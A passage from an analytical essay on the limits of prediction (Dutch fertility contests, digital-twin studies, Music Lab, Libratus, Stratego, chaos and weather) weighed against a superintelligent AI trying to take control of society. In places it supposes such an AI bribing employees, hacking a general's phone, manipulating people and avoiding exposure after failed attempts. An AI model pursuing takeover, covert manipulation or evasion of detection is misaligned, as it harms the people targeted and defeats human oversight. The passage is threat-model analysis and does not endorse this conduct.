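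Savcisens and colleagues also looked at five people who died although the model had placed them in or near its safest group. Two had accidents, two had cancer (of the brain and the cervix) and one had a heart attack. Better medical data might have helped the model predict some of these deaths, but probably not the accidents.

Accuracy also depends heavily on what is being predicted. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* tests how well basic social and demographic facts predict people's exact age at death. The best model reached an R² of just 0.013, and most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82.

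In the most thorough contest so far, 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to try to predict which residents of the Netherlands aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023 (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026, *Births are difficult to predict*). Some teams had official registers covering nearly six million people and going back to the mid-1990s, and could use a national supercomputer. Others had a survey with known outcomes for only 1,382 people, but it also covered health, values, relationships and whether people wanted children.

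The organisers used a score called F1. It combines *precision*, the share of predicted births that really happened, with *recall*, the share of actual parents whom the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Best model using | People who had a child | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | 15% | 55% | 64% | 0.59 |
| Survey | 22% | 91% | 66% | 0.76 |

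Part of the survey's lead comes from the larger share of parents in its sample, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. When Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the survey score fell to 0.63. The survey model still made smaller errors than the register model when they tested both on the same people. Its most useful information was what people had said about wanting children. A model that used only this information scored 0.64, and most of the survey models the teams submitted did no better. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68 on the people for whom both were available, so the register data did contain some information that the survey model lacked.

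Training on more people and using more elaborate methods did not help much. The register model almost stopped improving after about 100,000 training cases, although it had four million. A version of life2vec and a language model that one team adapted to the task both scored 0.57, slightly below an older method based on decision trees. The contest ended in October 2024, so the language model entered in it is a poor guide to what the best systems can do now. But a newer model would have only the same registers to learn from, and they contain no record of what people want.

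Sivak and colleagues then estimated how well a perfectly informed forecaster could do. They simulated people whose age, partner and wish for a child were fully known, and left three things to chance: the month a couple conceives, whether the pregnancy survives and whether contraception fails. The best possible F1 was between 0.88 and 0.96 for the registers and between 0.86 and 0.94 for the survey, depending on how many births they attributed to failed contraception. The real models scored well below that, so chance in conception and pregnancy accounts for only part of their error. The rest comes from missing facts, weak methods or other kinds of chance, such as when someone meets a partner or loses a job.

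### Simulated people

A long interview might help even more than simply asking people what they want. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer other questions as that person would.

On the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about American attitudes, the simulated people picked the same answer as the real ones about 69 per cent of the time. The real people, asked again two weeks later, repeated their own answers only about 81 per cent of the time. Park and colleagues divide the first figure by the second to get a score of 85 per cent. Simulations given only a person's basic demographics scored about 71 per cent on the same measure, so the interviews improved the predictions. In economic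 games played for money, the interview-based simulations' score fell to 66 per cent.

In 2025, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, by Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues, compared people who had already answered hundreds of questions with simulated versions of them. Across 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, the average correlation between real and simulated answers was only about 0.2, and the simulated answers varied less. The detailed personal data helped somewhat in ranking people against one another but did little to predict anyone's exact answer.

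These two results are compatible. Many survey questions have a popular answer, so a simulation can often match a person with little information about what sets that person apart. Such matches don't raise a correlation, because it measures only differences between people. The second study is therefore probably more relevant to a planner who wants to predict how a particular official will react to a particular offer. But both studies tested what people say in a questionnaire or an experiment, usually within weeks or months, which is much less than predicting what they will do with their lives. The language models have also improved a great deal since then.

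### Songs and tweets

Popularity raises a different problem, because people copy one another. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published the Music Lab experiment, which effectively ran the same history several times. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned each of the others to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All the worlds started with no downloads.

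The worlds ended up with different hits, although they had the same songs and, on average, the same sort of visitors. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th among visitors who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still had some effect, as the best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well. When the researchers made the download counts more prominent by listing the songs in order of popularity, success became more unequal and harder to predict.

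A forecaster with perfect data about the songs and listeners' average tastes would have made the same prediction for all eight worlds and been wrong about most of them. To do better, the forecaster would have needed to know who would arrive first and what they would pick.

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) studied the same question outside the laboratory. They collected 852 million Twitter posts from February 2015 that contained links and tried to predict how many times other users would share each one. The models could use facts about the post, its topic and its author, but nothing that happened after it appeared. The best model reached an R² of 0.48, and almost all of this came from how widely other users had shared the author's earlier posts. Models that used only the content had an R² below 0.05.

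They also simulated posts spreading through an artificial network of seven million users, where they could give the forecaster perfect knowledge of the network, the author and how infectious each post was. Every user who shared a post had a fixed chance of passing it on to each follower. If all posts were equally infectious, the forecaster could reach an R² of about 0.93. When infectiousness varied by just 15 per cent around a low average, the limit dropped to 0.60, probably because the most infectious posts sometimes spread very widely and sometimes hardly at all.

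Small errors in estimating infectiousness also made forecasts much less accurate. In one set of simulations, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the error in the forecaster's estimate rose from 20 to 30 per cent. This suggests that it would be hard to design a message that is sure to spread. However, the randomness in the simulation is an assumption, and a forecaster who knew which users were online and in what mood might predict some of what the model treats as random.

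Forecasts improve a lot once a post has started to spread. Martin and colleagues call using this early data "peeking" and exclude it, because they want to know whether anyone can tell in advance what will succeed. But a planner has no reason to exclude it, since they could release a hundred messages and then promote the three that are doing well, without having to predict which ones beforehand.

### Missing data or chance?

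Sara McLanahan, who led the study behind the Fragile Families Challenge, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that the Challenge's results could mean either that luck plays a major role in people's lives or that social scientists' theories are missing some important variables.

The agreement between the teams suggests that they had extracted most of what the data contained. Unrecorded facts and unforeseeable events would both leave every team with the same errors, so the agreement does not show why the rest was absent, although people often cite it as evidence of chance.

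There is good evidence that some of the missing facts could be found. The Dutch survey predicted better than the registers largely because it asked people about their plans. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models could predict both outcomes from essays by members of a British group born in 1958, about as well as or better than genetic data or expert assessments could. Ability shows in how a person writes, though, so it is easier to predict from essays than an eviction would be. None of the contests gave the teams people's private messages, which an AI might well be able to get.

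The evidence for chance is strongest where researchers could do more than fit models to records. In Music Lab, researchers reran the same situation and got different results. The timing of a conception depends partly on events inside cells that nobody is likely to record. Sivak and colleagues accept that some of what they call chance may have causes science could one day measure, but they argue that much of it is irreducible in practice. This practical sense is what matters for a planner, because a planner can't use a fact it can't obtain in time.

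Which explanation applies also changes over time. When Bella was nine, her father's death was not a missing variable, because it had not happened yet. By the time she was 14, it might have been in a register. Yan and Rahal similarly argue that voting is easier to predict for the next election than for one three elections away. So a planner who keeps collecting data can record many chance events after they happen and use them in later predictions.

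These studies don't rule out large improvements in prediction, but nothing in them suggests that anyone could accurately predict most individual lives several years ahead.

### One person and a million people

Poor predictions about individuals are compatible with excellent predictions about a population. Take a million people who each have a 15 per cent chance of having a child in the next three years, and suppose that nobody can tell them apart. The best guess for any one of them is "no child", and it will be wrong about 150,000 times. But if their outcomes are independent, the total has a standard deviation of

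√(1,000,000 × 0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 357.

A forecast of 150,000 births would then usually be right to within about 700, or half a per cent. The individual errors are no smaller, but they cancel out. Martin and colleagues cite earlier research on Twitter in which a model with an R² of only 0.34 for single posts reached about 0.98 when the researchers compared average predictions with average results.

Weak predictions can also be enough for a planner who needs some people but does not mind which ones. The Dutch register model was wrong for 45 per cent of the people it picked out as future parents, but its list still contained more than three times as many parents as a random list of the same length. An AI looking for a few employees who would accept a bribe could use a list like that, if a failed approach did not expose it. The list is far less useful if the AI needs one particular general to cooperate.

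This cancelling depends on the outcomes being independent, however. Suppose a recession or a change of fashion affects everybody at once, so that the outcomes of any two of the million people have a correlation of 0.01. The standard deviation of the total rises from 357 to about 36,000, and adding more people hardly reduces it as a share of the total. Births are fairly close to independent over a few years, which is why statistical offices can forecast them reasonably well. In Music Lab, people copied one another, and the totals became unpredictable as well as the individual choices. Bank runs and uprisings are similar, because whether one person joins depends on how many others have.

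## Hidden information and opponents who mean to be unpredictable

The families in these contests had no reason to mislead the forecasters. A planner trying to take control of a society would also have to deal with people who keep secrets, bluff, and sometimes choose at random so that nobody can guess what they will do. It would face *incomplete information*, meaning it would not know facts that matter, including what other people know and intend. Game theorists have studied this problem since at least the 1940s, and since 2017 computer scientists have built machines that beat the best human players at several games with hidden information.

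### Acting on a guess

A good enough spy could discover a poker player's cards or a general's secret decision to resign, but not a decision the general will make tomorrow by tossing a coin.

A player can deal with a hidden fact by giving each possibility a probability and revising it as evidence arrives. The rule for revising it is Bayes' theorem, where x is the hidden fact and y is the observation:

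P(x | y) = P(y | x) × P(x) / P(y)

Suppose a poker player thinks there is a 20 per cent chance her rival has a strong hand, and then he raises the bet. If he raises with 90 per cent of his strong hands and bluffs with 30 per cent of his weak ones, the chance his hand is strong goes up to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43 per cent. Say she can now pay £100 to see his cards and will win £300 if they are weak. Paying earns her about £130 on average, so she should pay, even though she will lose her £100 in about 43 per cent of such cases.

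But the rival decides how often he bluffs. If he raised with every hand, she would learn nothing from a raise and her estimate would stay at 20 per cent. Like a Soviet manager filing a false report, he can control what she learns from the evidence. Intelligence agencies face the same problem. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* lists corrupted data among the obstacles to AI prediction, along with the difficulty of collecting any data on targets such as North Korea.

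### Matching pennies

The simplest game of this kind is matching pennies. Two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then reveal them together. One player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose an AI wants them to match and a person wants them to differ. The table gives the AI's winnings, which are always the person's losses:

| | Person plays heads | Person plays tails |
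|---|---|---|
| **AI plays heads** | +1 | −1 |
| **AI plays tails** | −1 | +1 |

If the person plays heads with probability p and the AI plays heads with probability q, the AI wins on average

(2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

per round. A person who tosses a fair coin sets p to 1/2, which makes the first bracket zero. The AI's average is then zero whatever it does. It could have read everything the person ever wrote and still do no better than a small child, because nothing it knows bears on how the coin will land.

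The philosopher Michael Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) makes a more general argument about a person who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about anything else at stake. If this person picks at random from n options, the predictor will be right only one time in n, so having more options makes the person harder to predict. Scriven's example is a Soviet planner choosing an American city to bomb. If the United States puts all its antimissile missiles around one city, it has a 75 per cent chance of stopping an attack there. With two possible targets, it guesses the right city half the time, so its defence works 37.5 per cent of the time. With five targets, its defence works 15 per cent of the time.

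Scriven also claimed that such a person could be unpredictable without tossing a coin. If they know everything the predictor knows, they can work out the prediction and do something else. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that this argument tacitly assumes both sides have time to finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the person will do, which includes the person's attempt to work out the prediction. The more computing time one uses, the more the other needs, and there may be no amount that lets both finish. If only the predictor finishes, the prediction succeeds.

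This reply matters a great deal if the predictor is a superintelligence, since a person is unlikely to out-think it. But the person could act on a coin toss instead, which doesn't require out-thinking the predictor. Lewis and Richardson accept that a person who uses a randomiser becomes as unpredictable as the randomiser, "but no more".

### Why a coin is a weak defence

Most people are bad at being random without a coin to flip. In *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) had 52 students play 300 rounds each against a program, with money at stake. The program combined five or ten simple models, each of which predicted the student's next move from a different number of recent moves, and it followed whichever model had done best recently. It beat more than 95 per cent of the students. One student won only 47 rounds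 and lost 198.

An AI can exploit even a small habit in an opponent's play if the game is repeated enough times. Suppose a person playing matching pennies chooses heads 60 per cent of the time, and the AI wins when the coins match. By always playing heads, the AI wins an average of 0.2 of the stake per round, and after 100 rounds it has only about a 2 per cent chance of being behind.

People do not always play this badly. *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* reports that, against opponents with no pattern to exploit, players as a group responded to wins and losses roughly at random. Professional footballers mix their penalty kicks about as well as theory recommends, although professional tennis players change the direction of their serves too often. Anyone can also randomise by tossing a coin. But people first have to realise they are in a contest, and a bank clerk who gets an ordinary-looking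 payment request has no reason to randomise the response.

Randomising also doesn't improve a bad set of options. A besieged town that can only starve or surrender gains little by choosing between them at random. Suppose that in the coin game the AI wins 7 instead of 1 when both coins show heads. The person's best defence is then to play heads one time in five, but they still lose 0.6 per round on average, however well they hide their choices.

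In most of social life, unlike in matching pennies, one side's gain need not be the other's loss, and people usually want others to be able to predict them. An employer who paid staff only in randomly chosen months would soon lose them. An AI that offers people a trade they want does not have to outguess them, and they would hurt themselves by answering at random.

### Poker and Diplomacy

Like matching pennies, two-player poker has a mixed strategy that no opponent can beat on average, called a *Nash equilibrium*. But poker is a vastly bigger game, and nobody can write that strategy down exactly for its most popular form, no-limit Texas hold'em. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, describe how their program Libratus approximated one. Before the match, it computed a rough strategy for the whole game. During each hand, it computed a more detailed strategy for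 the rest of that hand that still fitted the rough one. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on AI and games, adds that Libratus studied which bet sizes its opponents used most each day, to find where its strategy needed more detail.

In January 2017 the poker program Libratus played 120,000 hands against four of the best specialists over 20 days. It won by about 15 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets) per hundred hands, a margin luck would almost never produce. It surprised them most often with overbets, which are much larger than the bets people normally make for the size of the pot. Libratus mostly did not try to exploit its opponents. It aimed for a strategy that would not lose to anyone, and it won money when the professionals played worse than that. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) therefore seems to misdescribe Libratus when it takes the overbets as evidence that a strong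 AI will exploit patterns in human expectations. A machine can beat people at a game of bluffing without predicting them especially well.

This guarantee does not extend to games with three or more players. Such a game may have many equilibria, and following one does not protect a player from losing. *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024) explains that Pluribus, the six-player program that Brown and Sandholm published in 2019, therefore did not strictly aim for an equilibrium. It learned by playing against itself and searched ahead during play. It still beat professionals, though one of them finished roughly even, according to *SpinGPT* (2025).

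In Diplomacy, players also talk to each other. Seven players compete for control of Europe, make private promises that they are free to break, and then reveal their moves at the same time. Meta's Cicero, from 2022, used a planning program to predict the other players' moves and choose its own, and a language model to write messages that fitted the plan. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game. This was impressive for 2022, but much weaker than the victories at poker.

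### Stratego and chess in the fog

The poker methods depended on fairly little information being hidden. An opponent in Texas hold'em has one of 1,326 possible hands. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks in one of more than 10^33 possible ways. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, a program that reached the level of human experts but did not surpass the best of them.

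Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, did so with a program called Ataraxos. It first learned the game by playing against itself. A second network then learned from those games, where the identity of every piece was known, to guess an opponent's hidden pieces from their moves. During a match, Ataraxos uses this network to generate plausible arrangements of the opponent's pieces. It plays out its candidate moves against each arrangement and shifts towards the moves that do best on average.

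Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, while the program did not adapt. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one. Training it cost a few thousand dollars.

In fog-of-war chess, players see only the squares that their own pieces can move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that plays this game. Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, usually up to a million of them. It samples a few hundred, works out a near-equilibrium strategy for those and picks a move, sometimes at random from the best two or three. It beat the top-ranked human 16 games to 4.

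In Zhang and Sandholm's other tests, doubling Obscuro's thinking time from a sixteenth of a second to an eighth let it score 56 per cent against a version given half as long, but doubling it from 8 seconds to 16 gave only 52 per cent. Better methods made far more difference, with Obscuro scoring 85 per cent against the best earlier program. A superintelligence might therefore gain little in such a game by thinking for longer, but could gain a lot by finding better ways of thinking.

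The same approach now works in real time. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program in seven days on four graphics chips to play an online war game with hidden information. It beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

### Language models at the table

Engineers built each of these programs for one game or trained it from scratch for each game. Language models are more general but have had less success. *SpinGPT* reports that as of 2025 even the best of them could not play poker competently when simply asked to. They may well do better now.

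Language models are already good at noticing habits. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared them with 411 people at rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple programs, each with a pattern to discover. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 found the patterns in the non-adaptive programs much sooner than people did and won more often overall. People eventually reached similar win rates against those programs, and neither people nor models could exploit the most complex one. The models did worse against programs that adapted to them, which suggests they were better at modelling a fixed opponent than one that was modelling them.

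Researchers have also tested language models in negotiations, where both sides can gain from a deal but neither knows the worst terms the other would accept. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then held about 120,000 negotiations with one another. Warmth, dominance and planning all affected how well the AI negotiators did, much as in negotiations between people. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) sets up a stricter test, in which five models haggle over the prices of 600 products, with each model playing both buyer and seller against every model, including itself.

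Contests between models can rank them, but they are weak evidence of how much a model could extract from a person. A negotiator's score also depends on the other side, so *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark that uses business-school cases, predicts that negotiation will remain a hard test as models improve. For the same reason, an AI would gain less from people who had a capable AI negotiating for them.

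### From games to society

All these programs had a perfect copy of the game to practise in. Ataraxos learned from a simulator that performed millions of moves a second, and Sokota and colleagues claim only that their methods suit problems for which someone can build a fast, accurate simulator. Nobody has such a simulator for a society, so an AI that practised against simulated politicians would learn to beat the simulations, and the simulated people tested so far have been rather poor copies of real ones.

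A game also has a complete list of players and moves. Obscuro can list a million positions because the rules determine which ones are possible. A planner in society may not know that a particular journalist exists, or that an official can cut the power to a data centre. It cannot give a sensible probability to something it has never thought of. It could set aside some probability for surprises in general and keep resources in reserve, but that is much cruder than what Obscuro does.

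The lack of fixed rules can also help the AI. Poker players may not look at each other's cards, but an AI could break into a general's phone and remove some of the uncertainty that a poker player has to manage. Scriven points out that a predictor with secret information should save it for when the gain is very large, because acting on it may reveal that the secret is out. Human opponents aren't bound by fixed rules either, and could, for example, change the law or switch off the machine.

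Probably the most important way society differs from these games is that nobody can replay a position. Libratus lost many hands, but that didn't matter because it could always play another. The Generals.io program lost about a quarter of its games against one of the two best humans. If a single defeat would expose an AI, and it had an 85 per cent chance of winning each contest, it would get through ten contests only about one time in five. It would do much better if it could try again after a failure, or if its opponents never found out that it had tried.

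A planner with incomplete information can't be certain about single moves, but it can still have a lasting advantage. No planner can know how a fair coin will land, and one that can't see a card has to act on a probability. This uncertainty is enough to defeat a long plan in which every step depends on correctly guessing what a determined opponent will do. Nobody could have predicted which hands Libratus would win, but its edge was large enough that it was very likely to come out ahead over 120,000 hands. The chess engine that *If Anyone Builds It* uses as an example wins almost every game against a human. Where people can hide things, however, even a far better player sometimes loses, so its advantage is dependable only if it can survive those losses.

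## Chaos and the limits of forecasting

Chaos limits forecasts even when nobody is hiding information and the forecaster knows all the rules. Sceptics about superintelligent planning rely heavily on this fact because it seems to apply to any planner, however intelligent.

The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered the effect in a simplified model of rising warm air, which he published in 1963. People now call it the butterfly effect, but *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026) says that Lorenz never used that phrase and that his own image was a seagull. The butterfly came from Philip Merilees, who had to title one of Lorenz's talks while Lorenz was abroad.

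### How errors grow

Imagine two copies of a system that start a tiny distance δ apart. The system has *sensitive dependence on initial conditions* if the gap between them grows exponentially:

gap(t) ≈ δ × e^(λt)

The number λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*, the average growth rate of a very small gap over a very long time. If λ is negative, the gap shrinks, as it does between two pendulums that friction brings to rest. If λ is positive, the gap doubles every (ln 2)/λ units of time.

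Suppose a forecaster measures the starting state with an error of δ, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ. This happens at the time T when δ × e^(λT) = Δ. Dividing both sides by δ and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

Better measurement extends the horizon very slowly because δ is inside the logarithm. Each tenfold reduction in the error adds only 2.3/λ. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* that the formula holds only while both δ and Δ are small.

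In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, but the system also stays within bounds and keeps returning close to states it has been in before. Exponential growth alone does not make a system chaotic. If one saver deposits £100 and another £101 at the same interest rate, the gap between them grows exponentially, yet anyone can forecast both balances.

### Twelve bounces

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts uses pinball to argue that chaos limits every intelligence. He considers only the three round disks near the top of the board, which each have a radius R of 2 cm and are a distance L of 5 cm apart. He assumes that there is no friction and that the ball bounces perfectly.

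Suppose the ball is heading for a point slightly to one side of a disk's centre, so that its path would miss the centre by a distance b. It hits the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ, and the bounce changes its direction by an amount that depends on 2θ. If a second ball's path differs by a tiny distance db, its angle differs by dθ = db/(R cos θ), and the two balls leave the disk in directions that differ by 2dθ. When they have travelled the distance L to the next disk, the gap between them is at least

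2L × dθ = (2L/R) × db/(cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) × db = 5 db.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. After 12 bounces, it has grown by a factor of at least 5^12, or about 244 million. An error that began as the width of an atom (10^−10 metres) is now at least 2.4 cm, and the forecaster can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk.

In the horizon formula, λ is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. With a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, we can predict about three bounces. With an instrument a million times better, accurate to the width of an atom, we can predict 12. A further thousandfold improvement would add only about four more.

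Heninger thinks this last improvement is impossible even in principle, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle says that the more precisely someone fixes the ball's position, the less certain its velocity becomes. This seems to overstate the limit. By a rough calculation, the uncertainty principle would allow a precision of about 10^−17 metres for an 80-gram steel ball, enough to predict about 22 bounces. No real machine could come close to that precision, since the ball and the disks consist of vibrating atoms. The exact number matters little to Heninger's argument, because even 22 bounces is a very short game.

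Heninger and Johnson, writing for AI Impacts, conclude that any provably chaotic system offers "diminishing returns to intelligence". They compare three games. People already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can do better. In chess, there was a lot of room to improve on the best humans, and machines have done so. In pinball, nobody can plan a shot beyond a few bounces, and a superintelligence would soon reach the same limit. If much of society is chaotic, being far cleverer than people would bring only a small advantage in planning.

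Yet some people are very good at pinball. According to Heninger, professionals succeed by avoiding the chaotic parts of the board. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flipper.

When Heninger posted *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* on the forum LessWrong, one reader replied that this admission ruins the argument. Heninger had calculated how long a ball stays predictable when nobody is playing, then drawn a conclusion about how well somebody could play. Another reader quoted the writer Gwern, who says professionals can play for days without losing a ball and are limited mainly by fatigue.

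The critics are right that the 12-bounce limit puts no obvious cap on a player's score, but it does rule out some ways of scoring. No player can predict where the ball will be after its twentieth bounce among the disks, so a plan that depends on that prediction will fail no matter who makes it.

### Weather and climate

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar limit of about two weeks on weather forecasts to a 1966 study in which errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. Later estimates are slightly longer. One study found that cutting today's measurement errors to a tenth would allow useful forecasts of up to about 15 days outside the tropics. Comparisons between almost identical simulations put the limit at about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

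In 1969 Lorenz suggested that the true situation might be worse than the horizon formula implies. He thought that in some fluids there is a fixed time beyond which no improvement in measurement could extend the forecast. The reason is that small eddies turn over faster than large ones, so errors in them grow faster too. In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy half as wide takes about 63 per cent as long to turn over. Suppose an error spreads from each size of eddy to the next size up in about one turnover, and the largest eddies take a time T₀. Even an error that starts in infinitely small eddies then reaches the largest ones after

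T₀ × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + ...) ≈ 2.7 T₀.

Measuring smaller and smaller eddies extends the forecast by less and less, and the total never exceeds 2.7 T₀. In pinball, by contrast, each tenfold improvement in measurement would add the same number of predictable bounces, if anyone could make it. When *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* discussed Lorenz's idea, nobody had proved that the full equations of fluid flow set a finite limit like this on forecasts.

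AI has improved forecasts considerably despite these limits. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). The three-day hurricane forecasts from Google DeepMind's model are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. These gains are all in forecasts of well under two weeks, so they are compatible with a hard limit. But they also show that forecasters can be far short of a limit without knowing how to get closer.

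Vonich and Hakim doubt that the limit is two weeks. They ran GraphCast, an AI weather model, from 732 starting times in 2020, then adjusted the starting conditions so that the forecasts better matched the weather that followed. This cut ten-day errors by 86 per cent on average, and the longest runs still had some skill after 33 days.

This shows that there are starting conditions from which GraphCast can forecast a month ahead, but not that anyone could find them without already knowing the future. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to a different AI model, its errors fell by 21 per cent at most, so many of the adjustments probably compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes. The version of GraphCast they used also leaves out small-scale weather, where errors grow fastest. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) examines the open question of whether AI weather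 models reproduce the butterfly effect at all. If they don't, they will make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

A forecaster can often predict averages even beyond the horizon. For example, one simple chaotic system starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). Errors double at each step on average, so someone who knows the starting number to ten decimal places can forecast only about 33 steps. But for almost any starting number, x will be below 0.25 a third of the time in the long run.

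Climate is predictable in much the same way. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Climate scientists can estimate the warming from extra carbon dioxide because it depends on how much heat the atmosphere traps and hardly at all on today's weather. Similarly, a planner might be able to make strikes more common next year without knowing which ports will close on which days.

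Heninger and Johnson warn that in some chaotic systems even averages and other statistics change unpredictably, or settle into one of several patterns depending on how the system started. Societies may well be like this. For decades a postal service could use past figures to forecast how many letters people would send each year, but those figures became a poor guide once people had email.

### Chaos in the brain

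If people's brains are chaotic, an AI may be unable to predict even one person's response to a message. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews the evidence, starting with single nerve cells. In one experiment on connected neurons from guinea pigs, uncertainty about their state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. In another experiment, researchers flashed a light at the eyes of salamanders and humans. Below nine flashes a second, the retina responded to every flash in the same way. Above nine, the pattern of responses repeated every two flashes, above 12 it repeated every four, and above 15 the response was chaotic.

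Evidence about the whole brain is less clear. During an epileptic seizure, electrical recordings from the scalp are plainly chaotic, with uncertainty doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Researchers disagree about whether recordings from healthy people show chaos or noise. In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) adds that a healthy brain may instead be near a *critical* state, on the border between order and disorder. The Transmitter's *Is the brain uncontrollable like the weather?* illustrates this with artificial neural networks. If the connections are too dense, a small input makes every neuron fire, and if they are too sparse, even a large input dies out.

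AI Impacts concludes that where a brain is chaotic, even the best physically possible copy would stop matching the original within about a second. In that case, an AI could not manipulate someone by testing thousands of messages on a simulation of their brain and sending the one that worked. Better scanning would hardly help. If uncertainty doubled every 0.4 seconds, a scan a thousand times more precise would keep the copy accurate for only four more seconds.

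This is a good argument against predicting exactly what a brain will do, but a weak one against manipulation. Confidence tricksters manipulate people without simulating their neurons. A person's behaviour can also be steady even if their neural activity is not. In Park and colleagues' interview study, participants mostly repeated their survey answers two weeks later.

AI Impacts accepts much of this. It says that some parts of the brain are not chaotic, some chaotic activity has stable statistics, and people predict one another fairly well by imagining themselves in the other person's place. It still thinks the limit on manipulation may be fairly low. It suggests checking this against the most effective brainwashing people have achieved, but had not done so.

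### Is a society chaotic?

Small events sometimes have large effects, as they did in Music Lab. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. But many small differences disappear. Someone who misses a bus usually takes the next one, and by the evening the delay no longer matters.

To be chaotic in the strict sense, a society would also have to keep returning close to earlier states. AI Impacts says this condition seems harder for societies to meet. Europe, for example, has not returned to a state close to that of 1914. If a society never repeats itself, its Lyapunov exponent may not be well defined, because the exponent is an average over a very long period in which the system keeps behaving in the same general way.

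Researchers can test for chaos by searching a long record for pairs of moments when the system was in nearly the same state. They then measure how quickly the paths that followed those moments moved apart. If the logarithm of the average gap rises in a straight line over time, the slope is an estimate of λ. When they have a record of only one quantity, such as a share price, they can use several successive values in place of the full state.

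This needs an enormous amount of data. Suppose the state of the system has d independent variables, and two states count as close if they differ by less than about a tenth of each variable's range. A researcher then needs roughly 10^d observations before a typical state has a close match, which is 1,000 for three variables and 10 billion for ten. A country that has published quarterly economic figures since 1950 has only about 300.

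Random shocks also drive similar states apart, and they are hard to tell from chaos in a short record with measurement errors. When the rule 4x(1 − x) generates a series, plotting each value against the next gives a neat curve, which shows that the numbers are not random. The same plot for a computer's random-number generator is a shapeless cloud, even though the generator also follows fixed rules. Chaotic systems with many variables usually produce such a cloud too.

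Researchers sometimes compare a real record with artificial ones that have similar correlations but are otherwise random. AI Impacts cites a 1995 study that did this with brain recordings from people at rest. The study found that the recordings differed from the artificial ones, but did not find chaos with only a few variables.

Traffic is the clearest social example AI Impacts offers, since the flow of cars can vary chaotically. Some researchers have reported chaos in financial markets, but AI Impacts is sceptical because markets involve so many variables that chaos is hard to distinguish from noise, and because traders who found a pattern would make money from it until it disappeared.

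Nobody has measured a Lyapunov exponent for a whole society, so we can't use the horizon formula to calculate how many months or years ahead a superintelligence could forecast politics. Knowing whether forecast errors come from chaos or outside shocks would still be useful to a planner. Better measurements of the present extend a forecast a little if the cause is chaos, but they don't help predict a shock that has left no trace yet.

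### Can anyone model a complex system?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith base their case against general AI on complexity as a whole. Chaos is only one of seven features they attribute to complex systems. The others include parts that can change their function, a boundary with the surroundings that keeps shifting, and a steady supply of energy that prevents the system from settling down.

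1. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
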